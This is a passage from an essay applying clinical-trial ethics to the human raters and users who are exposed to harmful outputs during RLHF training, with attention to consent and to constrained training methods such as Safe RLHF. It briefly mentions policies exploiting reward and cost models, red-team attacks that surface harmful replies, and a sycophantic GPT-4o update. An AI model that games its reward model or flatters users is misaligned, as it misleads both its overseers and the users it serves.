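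The limit doesn't seem to stop useful work. In 2015, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* on early-stage drug trials at Pfizer, in which about 11,000 healthy people took a study drug. About 0.3% had a serious adverse event, and nobody died.

Applying the 1% limit to rating would require deciding what counts as one study. A rater who reads 100 outputs a day for 200 days reads 20,000 outputs. To keep the total chance of serious harm below 1%, the average risk from each output has to be below one in two million. A developer that judged each batch of work separately could stay under the limit every day and still exceed it over the year. Britain's drug researchers face a similar problem with people who join one trial after another, and use a shared database to stop volunteers from taking part too often. There is no widely known equivalent for raters who work for several companies.

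Unlike the weighted sums in the previous section, a cap on each person's risk doesn't depend on the number of users. It would rule out leaving five raters with a lasting illness to improve a chatbot's tone if each had faced more than a 1% chance of that illness. It would allow the same outcome if the work was spread over many thousands of raters and each faced a tiny risk. Some people will find that too permissive, but most societies treat ordinary dangerous work this way.

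Developers can also learn from drug trials how to expose people to something unknown. In March 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave a new antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men in quick succession. All six became critically ill with organ failure. Regulators have since advised researchers to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others. A developer could likewise show a new kind of disturbing output to one well-supported rater and ask about its effects before sending it to a hundred.

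The comparison has limits. The harm from rating is usually psychological and may build up over months, whereas most early drug trials are short and keep volunteers under medical observation. Researchers in those trials also mainly measure side effects, whereas raters' choices don't record the harm.

### Which users are like patients?

Users fall between patients and raters. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is in much the same position as a patient. If the same person later requests a birthday poem and is asked to pick the better of two versions, they are doing a rater's job without pay, though the risk is usually trivial.

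The arguments about patients mostly carry over to users who depend on the answer. Ordinary care is the model they would otherwise have used, and a fair test requires real doubt among experts about whether the candidate is worse for them. London's standard is helpful here because it depends on whether any informed group would recommend the option for that person's good. Evidence that people enjoy a model or return to it more often wouldn't meet that standard.

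Developers can also respond to evidence more fully than doctors can. Sim asks why an adaptive trial that sends new patients to the better treatment doesn't also move those already on the worse one. In medicine, moving them may be impossible or may ruin the comparison. A developer can move every user to the better model within hours and keep the data from earlier conversations. If a candidate model looks clearly worse for people in a mental-health crisis, for example, the developer can withdraw it from them immediately and keep testing it on low-stakes requests, such as birthday poems.

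## Consent of raters and users

Healthy volunteers in a drug trial take risks for other people's benefit, and this is acceptable partly because they agreed to it. Raters agree to a job, and users agree to terms of service. Whether such an agreement justifies exposing them to harm depends on what they knew, whether they could refuse, and how much harm consent can justify.

### What valid consent requires

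The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers should explain the procedure and its purpose, risks and expected benefits, and tell people that they can ask questions and withdraw at any time. They must also check that people have understood. That duty grows with the risk, and may call for a short test. Consent isn't voluntary if researchers get it by threatening harm, which the report calls coercion, or by undue influence, such as an excessive reward. Even an ordinary reward can be undue influence if the person is especially vulnerable.

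The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, sets many of the same requirements. Under the current version, from October 2024, researchers must also use plain language and explain who funds the work and how they would treat or compensate anyone it harms. People may withdraw without reprisal. If someone depends on the researcher, an independent person should ask for consent. By that standard, a supervisor who assigns a rater's future tasks would be the wrong person to ask the rater to take on distressing work.

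Neither document binds a company that trains a chatbot with its own money, but together they give a standard for judging what such companies do.

### Describing outputs that nobody has seen

Unlike a surgeon, who can list the known complications of an operation, a developer can't list what an exploring model will write next. The Belmont commission suggested a standard that fits this case, "the reasonable volunteer". Under this standard, people should know the range of risk and enough else to decide whether to take part in something that they don't need and that perhaps nobody fully understands.

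To give informed consent, a rater needs to know the range of content they may see and the worst case. The developer can tell them what subjects the prompts cover, what harmful content earlier raters saw and how often, and what the worst of it was like. It should also say whether it picks outputs at random or looks for ones it is uncertain about, since that could change what raters see.

For a rater who reads 100 outputs a day, "You will probably see descriptions of graphic violence most days" conveys the risk more clearly than "One output in a hundred describes graphic violence", which may sound reassuring. At that rate, the rater has a 63% chance of seeing at least one such description on any given day and a 99% chance over a five-day week.

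Content that nobody has seen yet is harder to describe. If raters have read $n$ outputs without finding a certain kind of content, a standard 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean outputs, the rate could still be one in 1,000, and someone who reads 20,000 outputs a year could see the content 20 times. This limit also assumes that later outputs come from the same policy and selection rule, but exploration changes the policy. So a developer should warn raters about the worst content it thinks the model could plausibly produce, even if no rater has reported any.

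Experts don't always agree on which risks to disclose. *SUPPORTing Premature Infants* recounts a dispute over an American trial that compared oxygen levels for premature babies. The federal Office for Human Research Protections found that the researchers had failed to tell parents about "reasonably foreseeable risks" of death or blindness. The *New York Times* agreed with the office, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* disagreed. Defenders of the trial argued that babies outside it faced the same dangers. A developer can't make this argument about raters, because they wouldn't otherwise have read the outputs.

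Full disclosure would sometimes spoil a test. The Belmont Report allows incomplete disclosure only if the research truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers plan to debrief participants afterwards where appropriate. A developer could therefore withhold from raters which of two responses came from the new model, but would have to warn them that some responses may be graphic.

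### Odds that change and the therapeutic misconception

Patients in an adaptive trial have to understand that the odds of getting each treatment will change, that they may still get the treatment that is doing worse so far, and that the other treatment's lead may be due to chance. Sim argues that if evidence is strong enough to change the odds, it is strong enough to tell people about, including patients already in the trial, whose earlier consent may rest on outdated information. But patients who learn they are on the treatment doing worse so far may drop out, and doctors who know the odds may judge the results less fairly. Updating raters is easier because a developer can revise its description of the content before each batch of work and let people decide again.

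Sim also worries about the therapeutic misconception, in which patients believe that doctors chose a treatment for their individual needs when the trial assigned it at random. Some supporters of adaptive trials think these designs reduce the problem, because patients who join later do have a better chance of getting the better treatment. Sim replies that the odds depend on average results, not on any one patient's needs. Hearing that treatment "follows the evidence" may strengthen the belief that it is personal. Patients may also mistake an early lead for proof that their treatment works. These concerns are plausible, though Sim accepts that clear empirical evidence may be lacking.

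A user who asks a chatbot about chest pain will probably assume that the answer is the best the company can offer, when it may come from a candidate model that the company is trying out. Raters are unlikely to make this mistake, because they aren't looking for help. If two answers appear side by side, the user can at least see that the company is comparing them, but an A/B test usually gives no such sign.

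Some exploration methods work only because people lack information. Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments*, study a planner who wants people to try a treatment they expect to be worse than no treatment. The planner sees earlier results and they don't. It recommends the treatment to a randomly chosen exploring group, and to everyone else only if the early results strongly favour it. Nobody who gets the recommendation can tell which reason applies, so people follow it as long as the good reason is likely enough. If they expect the treatment to be worse by $d$, and think there is a probability $q$ that early results will strongly favour it, the exploring group can be as large as

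$$\frac{q}{q+4d}$$

of the people in that stage. With $d=0.1$ and $q=0.2$, that is a third of them.

Everyone in this model knows the rule, so the planner doesn't lie. But it withholds earlier results because some people would refuse if they saw them. The Belmont commission held that researchers should never withhold information about risks to win cooperation, and the planner comes close to doing that.

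### Zelen's design

Some trials have also included people without asking them. *Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) explains a method that the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed in 1979, in which researchers assign treatments before asking for consent. In the single-consent version, they ask only the people assigned to the new treatment. Everyone else gets the usual care and generally never hears about the trial. In the double-consent version, researchers ask both groups but tell each person only about the treatment assigned to them. Zelen hoped that more doctors and patients would take part, and that fewer patients would be disappointed at missing the new treatment.

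Both American trials of ECMO for newborns used the single-consent version. Ware defended it as a kindness, because the usual procedure would have meant asking the parents of a dying baby to agree to invasive surgery that the baby might then not get. Two review boards approved the Harvard design, though Ware conceded that withholding information from the other parents raised difficult questions.

Royall (1989), in *Comment*, called it "a grave error". Even if asking beforehand was too distressing, the doctors could have told the parents after the assignment about the study, the alternative treatment, the doctors' own opinion of what was best and the right to refuse. Royall also applied Ware's method of calculation to the ten babies randomized in Michigan. He found that the probability that ECMO was better was already 90% before the first Harvard baby entered the trial, which most parents would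 have wanted to know.

The physician and ethicist Truog notes in *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials* that babies on conventional treatment got the care they would have had without the trial, and that their parents might have gained nothing from hearing about a treatment they couldn't have. But the parents of a baby who died, Truog adds, might later discover that their child had been in a study. The federal office then responsible for protecting research subjects reprimanded the hospital, and its director said that the review board "made decisions that rightfully belonged to the parents". Truog concludes that the design is "probably unacceptable".

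Simon and colleagues accept the argument that usual care did not change only when the assignment doesn't restrict access to services that are normally available. The argument is weaker for the Harvard ECMO trial because, although ECMO was not yet routine there, the hospitals had the machines and staff, and random assignment kept some babies from receiving it. Zelen's design is easier to defend for mild additions to care, such as the supportive messages that researchers have tested this way with people at risk of self-harm.

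A developer could use the single-consent version for an A/B test by asking only the users assigned to the candidate model and leaving the rest on the current one. That would be better than asking nobody, and a user left on the current model loses far less than a baby who doesn't receive ECMO. But to keep the groups comparable, the developer must count people who refuse in the results of the group they were assigned to. If 60% accept, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of its true size, so the test needs $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many users as one that doesn't ask for consent. About 1.7 times as many people would then use the candidate model, which may be worse, though all of them would have agreed to it.

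### When a rater counts as a human subject

In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule require researchers who study people to have their work reviewed, or certified as exempt, by an ethics board. But the regulations bind only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow them, so a private company that pays for its own training is usually free to set its own terms. A few states go further, such as Maryland, which applies the federal rules to all research on people there, whoever pays for it.

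Even a university can often hire raters without treating them as research subjects, as Kaushik, Lipton and London explain in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. Under the Common Rule, a person is a human subject only if researchers obtain information about that person and use it in research meant to produce general knowledge. Raters who mark the nouns in a sentence provide information about the sentence, not about themselves. Researchers sometimes do this marking themselves and aren't considered human subjects, so crowdworkers who do the same task shouldn't be either.

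By contrast, the workers in an experiment by Kaushik and others were human subjects, because the researchers compared how two groups of them behaved. The researchers paid both groups 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and offered one group another 15 cents for every question that fooled a model.

Rating for RLHF is mostly like marking nouns, because choosing between two answers gives information about the answers. It is less clear whether raters are human subjects when they choose the answer they personally like better, since that also reveals something about them. Kaushik and colleagues discuss a study in which workers provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies so that researchers could train a safer one. Kaushik and colleagues think these workers may not have been human subjects either, even though writing toxic messages is riskier than most crowdwork.

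Whether a rater counts as a research subject depends on what the researchers study, not on how much the work might hurt the rater. When Welbl and colleagues asked raters whether judging toxic text had affected their well-being, they were collecting information about the raters. At an institution bound by the Common Rule, that can require review. Oddly, a team that showed people the same text without asking how it affected them might not need review.

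Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole in which one team collects data from workers and publishes it without names, and another team uses it to study the workers. Both studies might then go without review, though a single team doing both would need it. They propose closing the loophole by extending the definition to researchers who release such data. Only 14 of the 703 papers that used crowdworkers at leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 mentioned an ethics review or an exemption.

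One view is that only some crowdworkers should count as human subjects, and that employment and workplace-safety law should protect the rest. This suits rating, which is a job, but much of that law covers only employees. An independent contractor who rates outputs for a private company may have neither human-subject nor employment protections.

### Refusing a task that pays

The Belmont definitions of pressure fit raters badly, because employers don't usually threaten them and the pay is more often too low than too high. The lack of other work makes it hard to refuse. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that an offer doesn't coerce people if refusing it leaves them no worse off than before, but that it can still exploit them. On that view, someone with few options who takes a rating job can give valid consent, even if the terms are unfair.

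The situation changes once a rater has the job. If the platform gives less work to raters who skip tasks, refusing a task leaves them worse off, so the request is much closer to a threat. Suppose a rater earns $15 an hour and each task takes three minutes. Skipping three graphic tasks costs the rater $2.25. If the skips also lower the rater's quality score, and the rater loses the next eight-hour day of work as a result, that costs another $120.

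A developer can remove most of the pressure on raters to complete harmful tasks by paying for skipped tasks and leaving skips out of quality scores. If 3% of tasks are harmful and raters skip all of them, each usable rating costs about 3% more. Some people would also skip harmless tasks, but a generous monthly limit on paid skips would contain that expense. The Outlier worker, by contrast, earned nothing unless the model misbehaved, so stopping a task early meant losing the pay for it.

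The right to skip doesn't fully protect raters, because they may have to read part of an output before realizing what it is. The developer should put a warning first where it can. Skipping also affects the data, because if the most easily distressed raters drop out of a task, the reward model is trained on ratings from the people who mind graphic content least. But a skip is also useful information, since it suggests that the output was unpleasant to read.

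### Terms of service, opt-outs and waivers

Users rarely give informed consent by accepting terms of service. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for an invented social network, and 98% missed a clause in which they promised their first-born child as payment. Terms also can't describe a test that the company hasn't designed yet. Facebook relied on general terms for users' consent to its emotional contagion experiment.

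*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September 2026 article on the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarize what the user wanted, then rate and criticize several possible replies. They don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal details, but acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers.

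Cox thinks most of ChatGPT's 900 million users probably don't know that contractors may read their conversations. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself, which suggests they didn't expect a person to read it. The harm to users is mainly a loss of privacy, while contractors may have to read about a stranger's abuse or plans for suicide, so consent from one group can't replace consent from the other.

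ChatGPT has a setting that stops OpenAI from using a person's conversations for training, but users have to find and change it themselves. An opt-out helps only people who know what they are opting out of. It also covers only data, so someone who has opted out of training may still get a candidate model in an A/B test, where exploration could harm them.

The Common Rule allows researchers to go without consent in some cases, and its conditions are a useful test for companies too. Simon and colleagues list four:

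- The research adds no more than minimal risk.
- It would be impracticable if researchers had to ask for consent.
- Going without consent doesn't harm people's rights or welfare.
- Researchers tell people more afterwards, when appropriate.

Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016), in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, applied these ideas to experiments in which researchers' bots interact with people online. They note that asking for consent can intrude more than the experiment would. But they insist that an experiment without consent must clearly pose minimal risk, and they list disturbing content among the likely sources of harm. Researchers disagree about whether consent is always necessary. In a survey the paper cites, 22% of researchers who study online collaboration thought it was.

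Some tests would fail if people could decline. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh et al., 2025) describes a Meta system that responds to suspected scraping, the automated copying of data from Facebook and Instagram. For each suspicious request, the system chooses a response, such as doing nothing, setting a puzzle that is hard for software, or asking users to verify their identity. It keeps exploring because scrapers adapt. Compared with hand-written rules, it reduced abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no measured harm to ordinary use.

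There is a good case that asking for consent to such a test is impracticable, because scrapers would opt out and a detailed notice would help them evade the test. The risk is small if an innocent user only has to solve a puzzle, but it would be much larger if the system could close an account that someone needed for their business. Even mild interventions burdened users. When Wilson and colleagues saw signs that the system was too strict on the mobile website, they added a measure of users' experience, and the number of people leaving fell by 68%.

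A chatbot company testing a new personality can't use the same excuse, because it could ask for consent with a single screen, and the people who decline aren't attackers. For a trivial change, such as a different layout, the risk is so low that asking every time would mostly be a nuisance. But a candidate model that might encourage a suicidal user is too risky to test without consent, so the company should ask for volunteers or wait for better evidence from offline tests. Volunteers may be more confident and better informed than the users most at risk, so a test on them could miss harm to a vulnerable 2% of users.

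### Does consent cancel the harm?

If a developer solved these problems, so that every rater was well informed, fairly paid and free to stop, one could argue that the training objective should no longer count raters' distress. A boxer who agrees to a fight can't claim to be wronged by a fair punch, and Nozick would say the same of a rater who waives a right. The rater has already weighed the distress against the pay, so including it in the objective would count it twice and put the developer's judgment above the rater's.

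Consent can permit harm that would otherwise be impermissible. Sending someone a graphic account of cruelty to a child without warning wrongs them, while sending it to a rater who agreed to read it does not. But the harm is still bad for the rater. Suppose two methods of exploration cost the same and produce equally good models, but raters read 40 graphic accounts under one and 400 under the other, and they have agreed to either. If consent cancelled the harm, the developer would have no reason to choose the method with 40, which is hard to believe.

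The objection about double counting is partly right, because a full account of a rater's welfare should include the pay. If a rater would read a graphic account for an extra $5, and gets $5, the pay may offset the harm. But the harm has then cost the developer $5, which gives it a reason to show raters fewer such accounts. A flat rate for every task doesn't give it that reason, since it pays the same whether the output is a recipe or a description of torture.

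Research ethics also treats consent and harm as separate questions. The Belmont Report requires researchers to obtain consent, but also to ask whether they need human subjects at all and to reduce risks to those necessary for the research. It rules out brutal or inhumane treatment altogether. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers remain responsible for protecting participants even when the participants have consented.

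In an example from Scanlon, a city has to move hazardous waste. Officials fence off the site and warn the residents, but one goes in out of curiosity and falls ill. Scanlon thinks this person has little to complain about, because the officials had already done enough to protect people. If they had given only a warning, the resident's choice to go in would excuse the officials much less. Similarly, a rater's agreement does more to excuse the developer if the developer has first removed the harmful outputs it didn't need.

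With valid consent, a developer may expose people to more than minimal risk, but it must still weigh the harm against what it learns. It can reasonably give less weight to distress that an informed and well-paid rater chose to accept than to the same distress in a user who never knew about the test. People can consent only for themselves, so a user's consent does not cover a child whom the user injures by acting on a model's bad advice.

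## Training methods that limit harm along the way

Even with valid consent, a developer has to decide how much harm training may cause. It can penalize harm or set a limit on it. A penalty works like the weight $\lambda$ in the objective $J$, so a large enough benefit can justify any amount of harm. A limit excludes every policy whose harm exceeds it, however helpful the policy is.

Suppose one policy scores 5 for helpfulness and 3% of its outputs are harmful, while another scores 4 and 1% are harmful. With a penalty of 0.2 points per percentage point of harm, the first policy ranks higher, at 4.4 to 3.8. Tripling the penalty puts the second ahead, at 3.4 to 3.2. But if further training raises the first policy's helpfulness to 6 with the same rate of harm, it ranks higher again. A 2% limit on harmful outputs would still exclude it.

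Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie (2024), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials*, prefer limits to penalties because a new limit only removes some trial designs from consideration, while the effect of a new penalty is harder to foresee. One of their designs treats as many patients successfully as it can while keeping enough statistical power and few enough false positives. A developer could likewise set a minimum quality for the final model, then look for the training method that harms raters least. This would suit a company that knows what quality it needs but not how much weight to give raters' distress. Methods for language models have instead mostly maximized helpfulness under a limit on harm.

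### Safe RLHF

The best-known of these methods comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. It works in rounds:

1. Crowdworkers mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories.
2. They rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness.
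3. The researchers fit a reward model $R$ to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ to the harmlessness data. Harmful responses should have a cost above zero.
4. They train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit.

Ideally, every response would have a cost below zero, but training can't guarantee that for every possible response to every prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average:

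$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. They solved this with a primal-dual method, which works like a penalty with an adjustable weight. It trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. If all goes well, $\lambda$ settles at the weight for which the best policy just meets the limit, so nobody has to guess that weight in advance.

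Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. High and low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even moderate weights did worse than Safe RLHF. On test prompts that mostly concerned dangerous subjects, crowdworkers judged 53% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training.

The outputs raters saw probably didn't become milder at the same pace. After the first round, the researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies, and added those prompts to the next round. This helps later users, but it keeps exposing raters to the model's worst outputs.

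### Why training overshoots the limit

A primal-dual method raises the cost weight $\lambda$ only after the cost exceeds the limit, so the policy may be well over the limit by the time $\lambda$ is high enough to correct it. The high $\lambda$ then pushes the cost far below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, and the cost drifts back up.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the cycle with a simple game. In the case of two numbers, one player adjusts $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other adjusts $y$ to lower it:

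$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\alpha x_t.$$

The solution is zero for both, but each round multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the distance doubles in about 140 rounds. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy helps stabilize training, but the standard guarantees still apply only to the average over all the versions trained. A model that is over the limit for the first half of training and equally far under it for the second half meets the limit on average, but people who read its outputs in the first half are still exposed to a model that is over the limit.

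Researchers have proposed two repairs. Li and colleagues predict how the policy and the weight will change next, and use those predictions to correct each update. They prove that the last version then approaches the best permitted policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to 1, a penalty weight of 100 ensures that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most 0.01. Both results concern the policy at the end of training, so earlier versions may still break the limit.

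Whether a policy harms anyone when it breaks the harm limit during training depends on who reads its outputs. In Safe RLHF, reward and cost models score the responses while the policy is learning, and people read only what the researchers send for labelling between rounds. But these models make mistakes that a policy can exploit, so some newer methods do without them. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) describes a method in which people compare outputs at every update and also say whether individual outputs are harmful, so raters read outputs from versions that break the limit.

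### Keeping every version within the limit

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, describes a method that requires every policy run during training to meet the harmlessness constraints. This includes the slightly altered copies used to test which changes help.

Let $V_r$ be a policy's average helpfulness and $V_{g_i}$ its average harmlessness of kind $i$, which must be at least $b_i$. The difference $V_{g_i}-b_i$ is the margin. The method maximizes

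$$V_r+\eta\sum_i \log\left(V_{g_i}-b_i\right).$$

The logarithm falls without bound as a margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier in front of the limit. The pull back towards safety equals $\eta$ divided by the margin. With $\eta=0.05$, the pull is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at a margin of 0.05, and 10 at a margin of 0.005.

A barrier is useless if training can jump over it, so the method moves cautiously:

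1. Training starts from a policy that is known to meet every limit with room to spare.
2. People judge whether outputs from the current policy are acceptable. The method converts their answers into an estimate of the margin, then subtracts an allowance for error. If 60% of answers are favourable, the Bradley–Terry curve gives a margin of about 0.41. With an allowance of 0.16, the method uses 0.25 instead, which makes the pull towards safety about 60% stronger.
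3. The method makes small random changes to copies of the policy. Each copy answers the same prompt as the original with the same random numbers, so the two answers are identical until the change makes a difference. People say which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless.
4. The method moves the policy in the direction that these answers favour, by a step too short to use up more than half of any margin.

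Under the paper's assumptions, all the policies stay within the limits with high probability. The room the proof guarantees shrinks quickly as more limits are added. It is at most about $0.083\eta$ with one limit and $0.0000095\eta$ with three. A developer who wants separate limits on toxicity, deception and privacy violations therefore gets a much weaker guarantee.

### What the safe method gave up

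Chen and colleagues compared their method with the primal-dual method of Liu, Kline and Wei, using simulated raters in every test. The first test was a small artificial problem with three limits. The starting policy scored 3.87 for helpfulness, and the best possible score within the limits was 5.31.

| Method | Noise in feedback | Versions over a limit | Worst margin of any policy run | Final shortfall from best score |
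|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | Low | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| Safe exploration | High | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | Low | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | High | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

With low noise, the primal-dual method achieved 94% of the possible improvement and safe exploration achieved 60%. With high noise, they achieved 87% and 35%. The primal-dual method came close to meeting the limits on average in the second half of training, as its theory predicts, but about two thirds of its versions broke at least one limit.

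The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and changed only eight of its parameters. Scores from Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models determined how the simulated raters answered. On a scale from 0 to 5, safe exploration raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, and none of its versions was estimated to be over the limit. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions were over the limit. Its versions within the limit averaged 2.86, so about two fifths of its lead over safe exploration came from versions that broke the limit. Training on helpfulness alone reached 3.52 and ended far over the limit.

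Safe exploration's record of no observed breaches is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that none occurred. Its smallest estimated margin in the language-model test was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a version may have slightly exceeded the limit without being detected. The theorem doesn't rule this out either, because it bounds the chance of a breach by the number of updates times the permitted error rate for each update. With 300 updates and an error rate of 10%, the bound is 30, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a total chance of at most 5%, the permitted error rate would have to be 1 in 6,000, which would require more feedback or an even more cautious policy.

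### Safer outputs, but more of them

People have to judge harmlessness by reading outputs, so checking the limit exposes them to some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgments grows no faster than

$$\varepsilon^{-8}+d^5\varepsilon^{-7},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is roughly how far the final policy may fall short of the best permitted one, and $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters.

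In the first term, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of judgments by 256, because training needs four times as many updates, sixteen times as many outputs for each update, and four times as many judgments of each output. The factor of sixteen comes from the barrier. The best permitted policy usually lies at a limit, so getting closer to it means working with smaller margins. The method divides by the margin, so a slight error in a small margin changes the result a great deal. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore requires estimating the margin four times as precisely, which takes sixteen times as many outputs.

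The second term can be larger in practice. With eight parameters, $d^5$ is 32,768, so if we ignore the constants, the first term is larger only when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/32,768. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the second term by 32. Developers often adjust millions or billions of parameters, so the method is far from practical for ordinary training.

Even the small language-model test used 256 simulated raters for each question, or about 157 million judgments in a run. At ten seconds each, human raters would need about 437,000 hours. The primal-dual runs used as many judgments, so safe exploration would clearly be better for raters than the primal-dual method in a run of the same size. It could still be much worse for them than conventional training. In the earlier example of passive sampling, 4,000 of the 400,000 exposures (1%) were harmful. If each of the 157 million judgments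 counts as one exposure, no more than about 1 in 39,000 could be harmful without exceeding that total.

The high-noise version of the artificial problem used a quarter of the outputs and an eighth of the raters per question, so it needed only 1/32 as many judgments. Safe exploration still broke no limit, but the final policy was less helpful. The extra judgments therefore mainly improved helpfulness, which suggests that a developer could ask raters for fewer judgments if it accepted a smaller improvement.

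### What an average can hide

All of these limits apply to averages, so a model could meet a limit of 2% harmful outputs and harm the same vulnerable 2% of users every time. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't enforce safety for each response, because doing so would focus training on the single worst case and make it brittle. A developer could set separate limits for sensitive subjects, such as self-harm, but under Chen and colleagues' method each new limit weakens the guarantee.

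The limits also apply to a different harm from the one raters suffer. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful because someone may follow them, but reading them may not distress a rater. To protect raters, a developer would need a separate limit on how distressing outputs are to read.

### Dose escalation

Doctors running drug trials have long had to give people drugs before anyone knows how much is safe. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) explains how they do this in early trials of cancer drugs. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, the one whose rate of harmful side effects is closest to a target, typically between 20% and 35%. They choose each patient's dose based on earlier results, because randomizing patients among all the doses would give some a dangerous amount and others too little to do any good.

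Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, add an explicit limit. They assume that the rate of side effects at dose $k$ is

$$p_k=x_k^{\,a},$$

where $x_k$ is a known number between 0 and 1 that is higher for stronger doses, and $a$ is unknown but the same for all doses. Suppose three doses have $x$ values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. If 3.2% of patients on the weakest dose have side effects, $a$ is about 1.5, so the model predicts rates of 12.5% and 35% for the other two. With a limit of 30%, doctors can rule out the strongest dose largely on the evidence from a weaker one.

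While the estimate of $a$ is uncertain, the rule allows doses that might be safe, so some early patients get too much. The expected number of these patients stays below a limit that doesn't rise with the size of the trial. However, the rule also starts by trying every dose once, which would be hard to defend if the strongest dose could kill.

In feedback training, raters could begin with mildly disturbing outputs and report how the work affects them. The developer would move on to stronger material only while reported harm stayed below a set level. That level should be far lower than 20%, because the work offers raters no medical benefit. No developer seems to have published such a scheme. Chen and colleagues' method of taking short steps from a safe start follows the same principle, but it controls the model's average harmlessness rather than the strength of the material each person reads.

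Outputs can't be ranked on a single scale of how disturbing they are. Someone who can read about a battlefield may find an account of a stillbirth unbearable, so a rater's reaction to one kind of material may be a poor guide to their reaction to another. The developer would need a separate scale for each subject and would have to let raters skip some subjects entirely.

### Interim checks, stopping rules and monitoring boards

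Many trials schedule interim analyses, in which statisticians examine the results partway through. Developers run similar checks on the quality of their models. Dai and colleagues tested and attacked their models between rounds, and Cursor tests each version of Composer before release. Checks on raters are rarer. Welbl and colleagues asked their raters about well-being every few hours, which gave them the data for an interim analysis. Collecting such data protects people only if someone is ready to act on it.

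A useful stopping rule for raters could be very simple. Suppose 50 people start a new task, and the developer will pause it if eight or more say it affects them much worse than similar work without harmful content. The rule would needlessly pause the task less than 1% of the time if the true rate is 6%, and would pause it more than 99% of the time if the rate is 30%. The two surveys of raters discussed earlier found roughly these rates, so a rule like this could distinguish an ordinary task from a seriously upsetting one within a day. It would miss rare but severe reactions, so a developer should act on a single case of those.

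No developer seems to have announced a stopping rule of this kind. The closest published method is in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025). It tests the finished model on prompts set aside during training, estimates the average harmfulness of the model's responses, and adds a margin for error. If the result is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model, and the developer can go back to the old one.

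For example, suppose 400 test responses have costs with a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is zero. At 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.08. A model with an average cost of −0.05 would fail, even though its average is below the limit, while one with an average of −0.10 would pass. Chittepu and colleagues make a pass more likely by training the model to a stricter limit than the test requires. The test is a good safeguard for later users if the cost model is accurate, but it comes too late for raters, who have already read the outputs used to train the reward and cost models.

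Clinical trials often let an independent monitoring board stop the study. A board for feedback training would receive raters' reports of distress, injury claims and data on how many people leave a task, and could halt the work without the training team's agreement. Independence matters because the team has a deadline and wants the data. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o but could not block it. No major developer seems to have announced an independent board to protect raters.

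### AI raters and filters

A developer can also avoid harm by keeping people from reading the outputs. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced people's judgments of harmlessness with those of a language model, which compared responses according to written principles. Safe RLHF similarly uses a cost model between rounds of labelling to score far more responses than crowdworkers could.

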